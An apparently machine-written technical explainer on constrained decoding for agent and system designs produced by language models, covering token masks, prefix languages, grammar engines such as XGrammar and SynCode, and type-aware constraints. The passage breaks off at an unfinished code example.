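# Constrained decoding for agent and system designs written by language models

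## Agent designs as text and the idea of constrained decoding

An agent system is a program that uses one or more language models to work on a task in several steps, often with tools such as web search or a code interpreter. Its design is a written description of its parts, how they connect and the order in which they run. Engineers wrote the early designs by hand. In more recent work, a language model writes the design as a graph, a configuration file or code, and another program turns that text into a running system.

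Language models make mistakes of form when they write agent designs as text, such as leaving a bracket open or connecting a part to another that does not exist. Constrained decoding prevents such mistakes as the model writes. Before each step, a second program, the constrainer, works out which continuations could still lead to a well-formed text, and the model may choose only among those. Researchers developed the method for tasks such as sentence parsing and code generation, and applied it to agent designs more recently.

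### One small design as a graph and as text

Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Grammar Search for Multi-Agent Systems*, describe two common ways to represent a design. One is a graph, with agents as nodes and communication channels as edges. The other is executable code, where the function calls and the flow of data define the system. One of the simplest designs in their paper is self-consistency: a model answers the same question five times in parallel, reasoning step by step each time, and a voter returns the most common answer. As a graph it looks like this:

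```
            ┌─> reasoner 1 ─┐
            ├─> reasoner 2 ─┤
question ───┼─> reasoner 3 ─┼──> majority voter ──> answer
            ├─> reasoner 4 ─┤
            └─> reasoner 5 ─┘
```

In the notation of Singh and colleagues the whole design fits on one line, `StepByStep[5] ⇒ MajorityVoter`. A configuration file for the same design might read:

```
{"nodes": [{"id": "r", "type": "StepByStep", "count": 5},
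           {"id": "v", "type": "MajorityVoter"}],
 "edges": [["r", "v"]]}
```

The reasoner and the voter are components, the building blocks a design may use. A model could get even this short file wrong in several ways. It could omit the last brace, which breaks the syntax. It could write an edge from `r` to an undeclared node, `w`. Or it could set the count to 1, which leaves the voter with only one answer to count.

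Singh and colleagues rule out the last of these mistakes with a context-free grammar, a set of rewriting rules that defines which strings are well-formed. Their rules sort components by how many answers they take in and give out. The derivation of the example starts with the symbol for a whole system and rewrites it as "a component with one input and several outputs, followed by something that accepts several inputs". The first part can become `StepByStep[5]`, and the second can become a component with several inputs and one output, such as `MajorityVoter`. Because a voter takes several inputs, no sequence of rewrites can put one directly after a single reasoner.

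A design that follows all such rules has structural validity. This doesn't guarantee task correctness, which means that the running system does what somebody asked of it. For example, five reasoners can agree on a wrong answer, and the voter will pass it on. The same gap exists in older uses of constrained decoding. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) applied a grammar to sentence parsing and required every output to be a valid parse tree, with balanced brackets and every word present, but the tree could still be incorrect.

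### Choosing tokens under a mask

A language model writes in tokens, short strings of characters from a fixed vocabulary $V$. A common word usually has a token of its own, while a rare name takes several. Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2024), in *SynCode*, lay out the standard procedure. Given the text so far, $y_{<t}$, the model computes a score $\ell_t(v)$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

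$$p(v \mid y_{<t}) = \frac{\exp \ell_t(v)}{\sum_{w \in V} \exp \ell_t(w)}$$

A decoding algorithm then picks one token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, and sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. The algorithm appends the token to the text, and this repeats until it picks an end-of-text token or reaches a length limit.

Constrained decoding adds one operation between computing the probabilities and picking the token. Let $A_t$ be the set of tokens that the constrainer allows at step $t$. Every other token gets probability zero, and the remaining probabilities are scaled up until they sum to one again:

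$$q(v \mid y_{<t}) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p(v \mid y_{<t})}{\sum_{w \in A_t} p(w \mid y_{<t})} & \text{if } v \in A_t \\[1ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose, for simplicity, that each component name is a single token, and that a model has written `StepByStep[5] ⇒` and assigns probabilities of 0.6 to `SelfCritic`, 0.3 to `MajorityVoter` and 0.1 to `Consensus`. In the grammar of Singh and colleagues, `SelfCritic` takes exactly one answer, but `StepByStep[5]` produces five, so the mask sets the probability of `SelfCritic` to zero. The remaining probabilities sum to 0.4. Dividing by that sum raises `MajorityVoter` to 0.75 and `Consensus` to 0.25, which keeps their ratio at three to one.

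Implementations differ in where they apply the mask. Ugare and colleagues multiply the probabilities by a vector of zeros and ones and then rescale. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) adds minus infinity to the scores of forbidden tokens before the softmax, which gives the same distribution.

Asking the model in the prompt to follow the rules has a weaker effect than masking. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained LLM Generation over a Refinement Order of Grammar Fragments*, explain the difference using the support set, the tokens that have any chance of being selected. Prompting and fine-tuning shift probability between tokens, so an invalid token becomes unlikely but remains possible, while a mask removes it from the support set. This holds regardless of the model's quality, but *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) points out that masking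 can also distort the model's preferences among valid texts.

### The prefix language

All the difficulty now sits in computing $A_t$. Write $L$ for the set of valid finished texts. A half-written design is almost never in $L$, so the constrainer needs a different set to test against. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, define it as the prefix language of $L$:

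$$L^p = \{\, s \mid \exists s' : s \circ s' \in L \,\}$$

Here $s \circ s'$ is the text $s$ followed by the text $s'$, which may be empty. A string belongs to $L^p$ if at least one continuation makes it valid. The word that Nagy, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *ChopChop*, use for such a string is "completable". For the running example:

| Text so far | In $L$ (finished and valid) | In $L^p$ (completable) |
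|---|---|---|
| `StepByStep[5] ⇒` | no | yes |
| `StepByStep[5] ⇒ Maj` | no | yes |
| `StepByStep[5] ⇒ MajorityVoter` | yes | yes |
| `StepByStep[5] ⇒ SelfCritic` | no | no |

A token is in the allowed set $A_t$ if appending it to the current text gives a string in $L^p$. The end-of-text token is in $A_t$ only if the current text is already in $L$. The guarantee follows by induction, because the empty text is completable, each allowed token keeps the text completable, and the writing can stop only at a valid design.

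A constrainer need not compute the whole mask in advance. The algorithm of Mündler and colleagues draws a token and tests whether the extended text can still be completed. If it can't, the algorithm sets that token's probability to zero, rescales the others and draws again. The first token that passes has the same distribution as one drawn under a full mask, and the extra draws don't require running the model again. The loop always ends, because the vocabulary contains all the common single characters and a text that can be completed has, by definition, some next character.

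The induction guarantees a valid text only if the writing stops by itself. If it reaches the length limit first, the output is a fragment that can be completed into a valid text but may not be valid itself. Such cutoffs caused the syntax errors that remained in the Python and Go experiments of Ugare and colleagues.

### Why an ordinary checker is not enough

Every programming language comes with a parser, and many come with a type checker, which tests whether each operation is applied to values of a kind it accepts. These tools do not directly supply the mask, because they decide whether a text is in $L$, while the mask depends on $L^p$.

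A parser's yes-or-no result is not enough to build a mask, because it does not separate text that needs more tokens from text that no further tokens can make valid. The parser correctly rejects `StepByStep[5] ⇒` because the design is unfinished, but a mask based on such errors would forbid the opening tokens of nearly every design. A mask that ignored errors in unfinished text would also fail, because it would allow `StepByStep[5] ⇒ SelfCritic`, which no continuation can fix.

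Type errors show this more clearly, because an unfinished text can look complete and wrong. Nagy and colleagues give the example of `1 + myString`, which a checker would likely reject as an attempt to add a number to a string. But the model may be about to write `1 + myString.length`, which is valid. In their toy task, the model must write a sum of odd integers with an even total. A checker would reject `1+2` because 2 is even, though the text can still be completed correctly, for instance as `1+221`. Once the model writes `1+2+`, no valid completion remains, because the second plus sign ends the number at 2.

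Deciding completability means reasoning about all possible continuations, usually infinitely many. Efficient methods exist for context-free grammars, but Nagy and colleagues note that the problem can be undecidable for richer rules, even when any single finished program is easy to check. Constrainers then have to approximate.

A more mundane obstacle is that a parser reads the units of the formal language, such as a bracket or a whole name, while the model emits tokens from its own vocabulary. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes how one model token may cover several of the parser's units, or only part of one.

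### Sound and complete

An approximate constrainer can allow invalid outputs or block valid ones. In logicians' terms, a constrainer is sound if every finished output it allows is valid, and complete if it allows every valid output. A constrainer that permits only the five-reasoner design is sound but nearly useless, while one that permits all text is complete but constrains nothing.

Mündler and colleagues describe the same trade-off in terms of sets. If the constrainer accepts only a subset of $L$, every output is valid, but the model can't write some valid programs. If it accepts a superset, the model can write every valid program, but also some invalid ones. Their type constrainer accepts a subset. To ensure that its search for a usable type ends, it skips highly complex types, so it will sometimes block a program that would have compiled.

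Nagy and colleagues call their monitor, the part that judges unfinished text, sound if everything it accepts is completable, and complete if it accepts everything completable. They call the decoding procedure as a whole sound if it returns only valid texts. Their procedure is sound even when the monitor is not, because it checks the finished text and discards it if it fails. An unsound monitor still wastes search, since the model generates tokens for texts that the final check will discard.

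Papers disagree on what "sound" and "complete" mean. Ugare and colleagues call their algorithm sound because it keeps every syntactically valid token, and complete, under certain conditions, because it rejects every invalid one. *ChopChop* uses the two words in nearly the opposite way. A soundness theorem may therefore guarantee that the decoder never outputs an invalid design or that it never rules out a valid one, depending on the paper's definition.

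### Five ways to get a valid design

Token masks are the only method here that is constrained decoding in the strict sense, because they act as the model chooses each token. They need access to the model's token probabilities at every step. In 2023, *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* noted that users could not apply its method to services such as OpenAI's, which did not expose these probabilities. Closed services have since added their own constrained decoding.

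An edit mask works on units larger than tokens. The system builds a design graph through small edits, such as adding a component or an edge, and recomputes the list of permitted edits before each one. *CollabFlow* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to assemble teams of agents in this way. The model assigns a probability to every legal edit, and the system rescales these probabilities and samples an edit, using the masking formula above with edits in place of tokens. *Inherit-MAS* (2026) likewise gives its model a finite list of edits to an existing workflow. Unfinished work is again a problem, because a graph under construction cannot be judged by running it. *MoFlow* (Lu, Lozano and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate neural network to predict how good a partial workflow will turn out to be.

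Agent systems can also be designed without a language model. Singh and colleagues start from the top symbol of their grammar and apply rewriting rules at random until only components remain. Every result is valid by construction, whereas 23% of the designs from ADAS, a system in which a language model writes free-form code, either failed to run or scored zero. A language model still does the reasoning when the finished system runs, but it doesn't help choose the structure, so anything it knows about which structures suit which tasks goes unused.

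The most familiar approach is to let the model propose anything, check the proposal with a validator, and have the model try again if it is rejected. *ComfySearch* (2026) does this for each edit to a workflow in ComfyUI, a tool for building image-generation workflows from connected nodes. Its validator returns a diagnostic message with each rejection, which can help the model with its next attempt. A mask provides no such explanation, but it never uses a model call on a proposal that fails. Some systems combine the approaches. *Inherit-MAS* has its menu of edits and also allows one extra model call to repair malformed JSON.

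A designer, human or machine, can write a design in a short notation that an ordinary program compiles into the full text. In *Grammar Search*, every component name stands for a tested fragment of code with a common interface, which takes the task and a list of answers and returns a list of answers. Expanding `StepByStep[5] ⇒ MajorityVoter` joins two of these fragments. Because the designer doesn't write the code in them, it can't introduce errors there such as a missing brace. The short notation must still be valid, which a grammar, a mask or a validator can ensure.

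Huang and colleagues point out that masking tokens, masking whole edits and retrying after rejection are different samplers, so they can give the same valid design different probabilities even when they enforce the same rules.

### Proofs, experiments, benchmarks and audits

Few published studies mask tokens while a model writes an agent design. Most of the evidence comes from related areas such as program code, circuits, process models and workflow search, and how far it applies to agent designs depends on the kind of evidence.

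A proof covers every possible output, as long as its assumptions hold. The soundness theorem in *CollabFlow* assumes that each accepted edit preserves the rules and that the system accepts a stop only on a complete, valid team. A bug in the checking code would break the assumption, and the theorem, though still correct, would then not apply to the system. Zhang and colleagues state that a mask's guarantee covers the decoding procedure, but not termination or what the program means. A controlled experiment runs the same model on the same tasks with and without the constraint, so it measures the constraint's effect for those models and tasks. Benchmarks compare many systems on one fixed set of tasks. If they score validity and correctness separately, they can reveal designs that are valid but still fail; otherwise they cannot. An audit counts the faults in systems that people have already built.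 It can find faults that no experimenter thought to test for, but it cannot establish that a constraint would have prevented them.

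## Fixed grammars and token masks

Singh and colleagues built their grammar by splitting four hand-designed agent systems into components. The five-reasoner design uses two of these, `StepByStep` and `MajorityVoter`. `RoleBased` reasons like `StepByStep`, but in an assigned role, such as a maths professor. `SelfCritic` criticises and rewrites one answer, while `MultiSelfCritic` does this for several answers in parallel. `Debate` has several agents argue over their answers. `Consensus` writes a new answer that draws on several earlier ones. The number in brackets after a reasoner is how many answers it gives in parallel, while for other components it is the number of rounds.

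The category names record only whether a component takes in and gives out one answer or several, so SIMO stands for "single input, multiple outputs". The rules fit into a few lines if the component names are short and a question mark follows any part that a design may omit:

```
System    → StartSI
StartSI   → StartSISO SI? | SIMO MI
SI        → SISO SI?      | SIMO MI
MI        → MISO SI?      | MIMO MI

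StartSISO → StepByStep[1] | RoleBased[1]
SISO      → StepByStep[1] | RoleBased[1] | SelfCritic[5]
SIMO      → StepByStep[5] | RoleBased[5]
MISO      → MajorityVoter | Consensus
MIMO      → Debate[2]     | MultiSelfCritic[5]
```

`SI` stands for the rest of a design that now holds one answer, and `MI` for the rest of a design that holds several. `StartSISO` is a separate category because `SelfCritic` needs an answer to criticise and so cannot come first.

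### Deriving a debate

One of the four original systems is a debate. Five agents with assigned roles answer the question, argue for two rounds, and pass their answers to a component that writes the final one. The grammar derives it in seven steps:

```
System
→ StartSI                                (System → StartSI)
→ SIMO MI                                (StartSI → SIMO MI)
→ RoleBased[5] MI                        (SIMO → RoleBased[5])
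→ RoleBased[5] MIMO MI                   (MI → MIMO MI)
→ RoleBased[5] Debate[2] MI              (MIMO → Debate[2])
→ RoleBased[5] Debate[2] MISO            (MI → MISO)
→ RoleBased[5] Debate[2] Consensus       (MISO → Consensus)
```

A model that writes this design from left to right sees only the components, so a constrainer has to work out which rules could still apply. After each component, these are the choices:

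| Design so far | Allowed next components | May the design stop? |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | `StepByStep[1]`, `RoleBased[1]`, `StepByStep[5]`, `RoleBased[5]` | no |
| `RoleBased[5]` | `MajorityVoter`, `Consensus`, `Debate[2]`, `MultiSelfCritic[5]` | no |
| `RoleBased[5] ⇒ Debate[2]` | `MajorityVoter`, `Consensus`, `Debate[2]`, `MultiSelfCritic[5]` | no |
| `RoleBased[5] ⇒ Debate[2] ⇒ Consensus` | `StepByStep[1]`, `RoleBased[1]`, `SelfCritic[5]`, `StepByStep[5]`, `RoleBased[5]` | yes |

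The design can't stop after the debate, because five answers remain and the system has to return one. After `Consensus`, it may stop or continue, for example with `SelfCritic[5]` to revise the agreed answer.

### Three states are enough

The choices after `RoleBased[5]` and after `Debate[2]` are identical, and the grammar's form explains why. Each of the categories `SISO`, `SIMO`, `MISO` and `MIMO` expands into exactly one component. Substituting the components for the categories, and writing out the optional `SI` as two cases, turns the rule for `MI` into this:

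```
MI → MajorityVoter    | Consensus
   | MajorityVoter SI | Consensus SI
   | Debate[2] MI     | MultiSelfCritic[5] MI
```

The other rules change in the same way. Every rule now produces one component, followed by at most one symbol that still needs expanding. Grammars of this form are right-linear, and a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise their strings. Here the machine needs three:

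| State | Components that leave one answer | Components that leave several answers | May stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | `StepByStep[1]`, `RoleBased[1]` | `StepByStep[5]`, `RoleBased[5]` | no |
| One answer | `StepByStep[1]`, `RoleBased[1]`, `SelfCritic[5]` | `StepByStep[5]`, `RoleBased[5]` | yes |
| Several answers | `MajorityVoter`, `Consensus` | `Debate[2]`, `MultiSelfCritic[5]` | no |

The constrainer stores only which of these states it is in, however long the design grows. The rules are still fairly strict. Nine components make 729 possible sequences of length three, and counting paths through the table shows that only 46 of them are valid designs.

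The rewriting does not change any mask. A theorem in *Attention Meets Reachability* shows that two grammars for the same set of strings allow the same next tokens after every prefix. However, the parser may do much more work with one grammar than with the other. The paper compares two grammars for strings of `a` and `b`. One is right-linear and needs a constant amount of work per token. The other has the rule "a string is a string followed by a string", which allows many parses of the same text, and a parser that records them all does work proportional to $t^2$ at the $t$-th token. A grammar that defined a pipeline of agents as "a pipeline followed by a pipeline" would have the same problem.

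### Nested designs need a stack

Singh and colleagues' notation describes a straight sequence of components. Many agent systems have loops and branches, and these can sit inside one another. Suppose that a notation adds two constructs, `loop( … )` and `if( … ) else( … )`, and allows any design inside the brackets. A loop that contains a branch could then look like this:

```
loop( Draft if( Search ) else( Revise ) )
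```

When the model closes the bracket after `Search`, the only legal continuation is `else(`. When it closes the bracket after `Revise`, it is back inside the loop and may add another component or close the loop. The constrainer therefore needs to track every open block in order, and a stack is the natural way to do this. Opening a block adds an entry to the top of the stack, and closing the block removes that entry, leaving the enclosing block on top.

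No fixed number of states can replace the stack if nesting may go to any depth. If there are more levels of nesting than states, two depths would share a state, and the machine would accept the same number of closing brackets for both. Capping the depth at, say, three avoids the problem, though the number of states grows quickly with the cap.

A pushdown automaton is a finite-state machine with a stack, and it is the standard device for recognising context-free languages. *XGrammar* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) uses a version in which every grammar rule becomes a small finite automaton. When one rule refers to another, the machine puts its current position on the stack, works through the other rule, and then returns. JSON needs a stack because its lists and objects can contain further lists and objects without limit. A configuration file with a fixed, non-recursive layout can be recognised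 without one.

### Tokens that straddle grammar symbols

So far the choices have been whole components, but a model writes tokens. A tokenizer might split `MajorityVoter` into `Major`, `ity`, `V` and `oter`. It might also have a single token for `] ⇒`, which finishes one component and starts the arrow to the next.

Most engines handle this with two programs borrowed from compilers, a lexer and a parser. The lexer groups characters into the grammar's basic symbols, called terminals, such as a name or a bracket, and the parser checks their order. The lexer's state shows how far the text has got into the current terminal, and the parser's state, including its stack, shows which rules are open. To decide whether to allow a token, the constrainer uses both states to work out which terminals the token could finish or begin and whether the parser would accept them.

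*Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* has a small worked example. The terminal B is an `a` followed by one or more `b`s, and the terminal C is an `a` followed by one or more `c`s. The grammar requires B and C to alternate, starting with B and ending with C. If the model has written `ab` and its vocabulary has six tokens, the mask comes out as follows:

| Token | Text becomes | Possible terminals | Allowed? |
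|---|---|---|---|
| `a` | `aba` | B B or B C | yes |
| `b` | `abb` | B | yes |
| `c` | `abc` | none | no |
| `ab` | `abab` | B B | no |
| `ac` | `abac` | B C | yes |
| `aba` | `ababa` | B B B or B B C | no |

The token `a` is allowed because a `c` could follow and complete a C. The token `aba` is rejected because its `b` makes the new terminal a second B, and no later text can make the output valid.

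The paper's tool, GreatGramma, computes such a table for every lexer state before decoding starts. It then inverts the table to map each sequence of terminals to all the tokens that could produce it. Many tokens share a sequence, so the parser checks far fewer sequences than there are tokens. *GrammarRL* (2026) also handles terminals that span several tokens by looking ahead across token boundaries.

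### Computing most of the mask in advance

Vocabularies now hold between 128,000 and 262,000 tokens, and running the parser on each of them at every step is slow. With the three-state grammar, the lexer and parser both have finitely many states, so a program can instead compute the mask for every combination of states beforehand and look it up during decoding. This fails when the parser has a stack, because the number of possible stacks is unlimited.

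Dong and colleagues get around this by observing that the top of the stack is usually enough to determine whether a token is allowed. If a token stays within the current rule, or enters a rule nested inside it, the rest of the stack is irrelevant. XGrammar checks these context-independent tokens in advance and stores the results under the position at the top of the stack. Only tokens that finish the current rule and continue into the surrounding one need a check at run time.

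In the nested notation, the top of the stack does not always determine whether the token `))` is legal. When `))` follows `Revise`, the first bracket closes the `else` block and the second closes whatever lies outside it. The token is legal if the branch sits inside another block, such as a loop, and an error otherwise, but the top of the stack is the same in both cases.

For Llama 3.1 and a JSON grammar, the validity of 1,134 of about 128,000 tokens depends on the rest of the stack. XGrammar cuts that to 120 by working out beforehand what text can follow the end of each rule and rejecting tokens that match none of it. It also saves memory by storing either the allowed tokens or the forbidden ones at each position, whichever list is shorter. One list is usually short because most positions allow or forbid nearly every token. For example, almost any token is legal inside a quoted role prompt,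 but only a handful are legal at the start of a component name. This reduced the memory for the JSON grammar from 160 MB to 0.46 MB.

Dong and colleagues also measured what each optimisation contributed. Without any of them, computing a mask took 65.8 milliseconds, about ten times as long as an 8-billion-parameter model needs to produce a token on a fast GPU. Simplifying the automaton reduced the time to 38.3 ms. Adding the stored masks cut it to 0.154 ms, and the remaining optimisations cut it to 0.018 ms. XGrammar also computes the mask on the CPU while the GPU runs the model, so little of this time delays the output. With a single request, XGrammar raised the time per token on the JSON schema task from 6.2 to 6.3 ms.

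Ugare and colleagues' SynCode instead looks up its masks by lexer state. At each step it parses the text so far and finds the sequences of terminals that could come next, along with any remainder that doesn't yet form a whole terminal. It then fetches a stored mask for each sequence and merges the masks. *Using Grammar Masking to Ensure Syntactic Validity in LLM-based Modeling Tasks* (2024) reports a slowdown of about 10%, even for complex grammars. However, preparation takes a long time and must be repeated for every new combination of grammar and tokenizer.

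GreatGramma shortens that preparation by considering only terminal sequences that some token can produce, whereas SynCode enumerates all sequences up to a fixed length. On grammars for Go, Java and Python, SynCode took between 9 and 54 minutes to prepare, while GreatGramma took between 25 seconds and a little over 4 minutes and was 17.71 times faster on average. GreatGramma then computed masks in 5 to 32 ms per token, compared with 47 to 71 ms for SynCode. Outlines, an older library that tests every token at run time, was ready within 5 seconds but then took 3 to 15 seconds per token. XGrammar crashed, looped or failed to compile on all three grammars, so its speed on JSON was little indication at that point of how it would perform on larger languages.

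### Faster engines since XGrammar

Agent software often supplies the grammar with the request, since each request may offer the model a different set of tools. Processing the whole grammar up front delays the first token. In *XGrammar-2*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) replaced the pushdown automaton with an Earley parser, which keeps a list of all partly matched rules and handles ambiguous grammars better. *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025) had already combined such a parser with XGrammar's stored masks.

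XGrammar-2 computes most masks only when the text first reaches a position that needs them. It reuses them in later grammars that contain the same rule, and it compiles grammars more than six times faster than earlier engines. This should suit agent designs, where adding one component to the library leaves most rules unchanged. XGrammar-2 can also switch grammars in the middle of a text. The model writes freely until it produces a tag, such as the name of a tool, and then the grammar for that tool's arguments applies.

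A different approach removes the run-time checks altogether. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, prove that the stacks which accept a given token always form a regular language, so a finite automaton can recognise them. For `))`, such an automaton only has to read as far as the block outside the branch. Merging the automata for all tokens gives one machine that reads the stack once and arrives at a complete, precomputed mask. The time no longer depends on the size of the vocabulary. With the Llama 3 vocabulary, the average times per mask, in milliseconds, were:

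| Engine | Java | SQL | JSON schemas |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGrammar | 310 | 325 | 26 |
| GreatGramma | 21 | 21 | 8.6 |
| LLGuidance | 1.4 | 0.83 | 0.073 |
| Parser stack classification | 0.0024 | 0.0026 | 0.0023 |

The XGrammar figures are hard to reconcile with the times its developers reported, which were below 0.04 ms for JSON. The two teams used different schemas and hardware, and the version in the table already had an Earley parser. Times from different papers are therefore a poor basis for choosing an engine, although the ranking within one experiment is more reliable.

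Parser stack classification moves computation into a preparation step. Preparing a JSON schema took about 28 seconds on average with the Llama 3 vocabulary, and preparing the SQL grammar took about 1.3 hours and 255 GiB of memory. The method also works only for deterministic grammars, in which the parser never has more than one option given the text so far. It suits a component library that rarely changes. If every request came with a new library, the half minute of preparation would often take longer than writing the design.

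### What the guarantee covers

*Attention Meets Reachability* proves that every output the model ends on its own is in the grammar's language, but nothing guarantees that the model will end its output within its token budget.

With the agent grammar, a model may never finish a design. After `RoleBased[5]`, it may write `Debate[2]`, then another `Debate[2]`, and so on forever. Each of these partial designs is completable, since one `MajorityVoter` would finish it, but the mask never forces the model to write one. If the model picks a voter or `Consensus` with probability 0.1 each time, the design will still hold several answers after 20 further components in about 12% of cases. A role prompt in a free-text slot may also run on until the budget is gone.

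An engine can close the gap by tracking the shortest way to finish. In the state with several answers, the shortest completion is one component, so once the remaining budget has room for only one more, the mask can allow only `MajorityVoter` and `Consensus`. This effectively restricts the grammar to designs of limited length, and it may cut short a design that the model would have continued.

The mask must also check whether the design can be finished, not just whether the parser can take another step. Suppose someone deletes `MajorityVoter` and `Consensus` from the library but keeps the other rules. The parser would still accept `StepByStep[5]` as the first component and then `Debate[2]`, but no sequence of components could reduce the answers to one. A correct constrainer would therefore have to forbid `StepByStep[5]` at the start.

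The mask also guarantees only that output follows the grammar as written, which may not match the actual language. Li and colleagues found that an SQL grammar distributed with SynCode had no rule for `NOT` in conditions, so a mask based on it would block many ordinary queries. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* describes a similar problem in Java, where a lexer that always takes the longest match reads the `>>` at the end of `List<List<T>>` as a single operator. The paper's Java grammar left out generic types, so the problem did not arise in its tests.

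Implementations also introduce errors. When Li and colleagues ran 1,000 real SQL files through the engines with the Llama 3 vocabulary, GreatGramma accepted 97.1% of them and another engine, Formatron, accepted only 67%. They excluded SynCode because it rejected correct tokens too often, probably due to a bug. SynCode's design leads to the opposite error, because it checks only the first two terminals of a token and so can let some invalid tokens through.

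### What a context-free grammar cannot express

The agent grammar is simple partly because its notation has no names. The configuration file for the five-reasoner design uses names, declaring a node `r` and later mentioning `r` in an edge. Standard results in formal language theory show that a context-free grammar fixed before the model starts writing cannot enforce three rules that such files normally need.

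**References to invented names.** If the model may make up names of any length, no context-free grammar can require an edge to mention a name that the design has declared. A stack returns its contents in reverse order, so it can check that a string is followed by its mirror image but not by an exact copy.

A grammar can restrict a program to a fixed list of function names, but this doesn't ensure that the design has declared the names it uses. To check declarations as well, a finite-state machine would have to distinguish every possible set of names declared so far. With 20 names, there are more than a million such sets.

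**Uniqueness of names.** If two nodes have the same name, every edge to that name is ambiguous. A context-free grammar can require two invented names to differ, because they need only differ in length or in one character. It cannot require three or more names to all be different, because comparing the second name with the first removes the first from the parser's stack, so it is no longer available to compare with the third.

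**Absence of cycles.** Many workflow engines reject a graph in which a component depends, directly or indirectly, on its own output. Suppose a list has the edges `y → p`, `p → x` and `z → p`, where `x`, `y` and `z` stand for names the model invented. The graph has no cycle exactly when `x` differs from both `y` and `z`. A context-free grammar can enforce `x ≠ y` or `x ≠ z`, but not both.

With a fixed set of nodes, a finite-state machine can rule out cycles by tracking which nodes can reach which others. It needs one state for each possible pattern of reachability without a cycle, so the number of states soon becomes impractical. Seven nodes already require 6,129,859 states.

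An engine that enforces these rules needs some memory besides the grammar, such as a table of declared names that it updates as the model writes. Another option is to choose a notation in which the rules can't be broken. In the notation of Singh and colleagues, data flows in the order of the text, so a design has no references to get wrong and can't contain a cycle between components. But each component receives answers only from the one directly before it, so a designer can't send one answer to two components or reuse an earlier answer at the end.

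## Types, scopes and names in a half-written design

An engine that keeps a table of declared names can also store facts about each name, such as its type (the kind of value it holds) and its scope (the part of the text that may use it). The set of legal next tokens then depends on what the model has already written. Most research on such constraints concerns program code. Mündler and colleagues work through the idea in detail for TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types.

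### Five ways to continue a function call

Their running example is a function that tests whether a string contains an integer. The model has written this much:

```
function is_int(text: string): boolean {
  const num = Number(text);
  return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

The variable `num` holds a number, but `parseInt` needs a string as its first argument. Mündler and colleagues compare five continuations:

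| Continuation | Syntax rules alone | With type rules | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `;` | refused | refused | the bracket is still open |
| `ber` | allowed | refused | it turns `num` into `number`, an undeclared name |
| `()` | allowed | refused | it calls a number as if it were a function |
| `, 10)` | allowed | refused | it passes a number where a string belongs |
| `.toString()` | allowed | allowed | it converts the number to a string first |

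Without type rules, CodeLlama 34B wrote `, 10)` after `num`, and the program did not compile because this passed the bare number. Under the type constraint, it wrote `.toString()` instead. A closing bracket directly after `num` would fail for the same reason as `, 10)`.

### A prefix automaton with types in its states

The constrainer behind the last column is a prefix automaton. An automaton reads text one character at a time and keeps a set of states, each of which represents one possible reading of the text so far. Write $\gamma(I, s)$ for the states it can reach from its initial states $I$ by reading the string $s$, and $F$ for the accepting states, in which the text is a finished program. The automaton has the prefix property if

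$$\forall q \in \gamma(I,s)\;\; \exists s' : \gamma(q, s') \cap F \neq \emptyset$$

Every reachable state in a prefix automaton can lead to an accepting state, whereas ordinary automata can have dead ends. A partial text can therefore be completed exactly when at least one state remains after the automaton reads it. To test a token, the constrainer feeds its characters to the automaton and rejects the token if no state remains. Because the automaton reads individual characters, it works with any model's vocabulary.

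The automaton creates states as it needs them, because a fixed list could not cover every combination of names and types. Each state records the names in scope and their types, the type of the expression just read, and the type that the surrounding code requires. After `parseInt(num`, the state records that `text` is a string, `num` is a number, the current expression is a number, and the call needs a string.

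Mündler and colleagues build the automaton by joining smaller ones as alternatives, sequences and repetitions. The part that reads an existing name has one alternative for each name in scope, so it rejects undeclared names. The part that reads a new name accepts any string except the names already in use. A valid continuation always exists, because the model can add another character to a name that is taken. This keeps names unique, which a fixed context-free grammar can't do for three or more names.

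The states also track whether a function will return a value. In one test, unconstrained DeepSeek Coder 33B wrote a loop that returns the largest divisor of a number and closed the function. If the loop never finds a divisor, the function returns nothing, although it is declared to return a number. Constrained decoding blocked the closing brace, and the model added `return 1`.

All this makes each test slow. When Mündler and colleagues tried to compute a full mask by testing every token in the vocabulary, every task ran past the five-minute limit, so their method draws a token first and tests only that one.

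### Searching for a route between types

The automaton must determine whether `num` can still become part of a string expression. In type theory, determining whether any expression of a given type exists is called the inhabitation problem. Here the expression must also begin with the text the model has already written.

Mündler and colleagues treat this as a search through a graph. The nodes are types, and each edge is an operation that turns a value of one type into a value of another:

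```
number ──.toString──> () => string ──()──> string
```

The middle type, `() => string`, is the type of a function that takes no arguments and returns a string. Reading `toString` gives this function, and calling it gives the string. This path exists, so the automaton allows the dot after `num` and then the letters of `toString`.

The search has two stages. The first finds the types that the unfinished piece could have without any further operation. There may be several, because a name can be half-written. If `x` is a number and `xy` is a string, both types are still possible after `x`, but only string is possible after `xy`.

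The second stage starts from each of these types and explores the graph depth first:

1. If the current type is the required one, the search succeeds.
2. If the search has already visited this type, it abandons the path.
3. Otherwise it tries each operation available on the type and repeats the procedure on the result.

The search ignores the other arguments an operation needs, such as the second number in an addition. Mündler and colleagues justify this by pointing out that the model can always write a literal value of the right type, such as `0` or `""`.

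Marking visited types does not guarantee that the search ends, because the graph can be infinite. Many values have a `valueOf` member, a function that returns the value itself. If `f` is a function that returns a string, with type `() => string`, then `f.valueOf` has type `() => () => string`, and so on. The search therefore skips a type with more layers of functions than both the current and the required type, unless it leads to a basic type that the search hasn't reached. For example, from `number` it skips `() => number` but explores `() => string`.

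Skipping types can make the search miss paths but cannot add false ones, so the constrainer stays sound but becomes incomplete. In experiments on writing and translating TypeScript, the constraint more than halved compilation errors.

### The same search over components

The following illustration carries the search over to agent designs; Mündler and colleagues did not test it. Suppose a notation lets the model name intermediate results, and it has written:

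```
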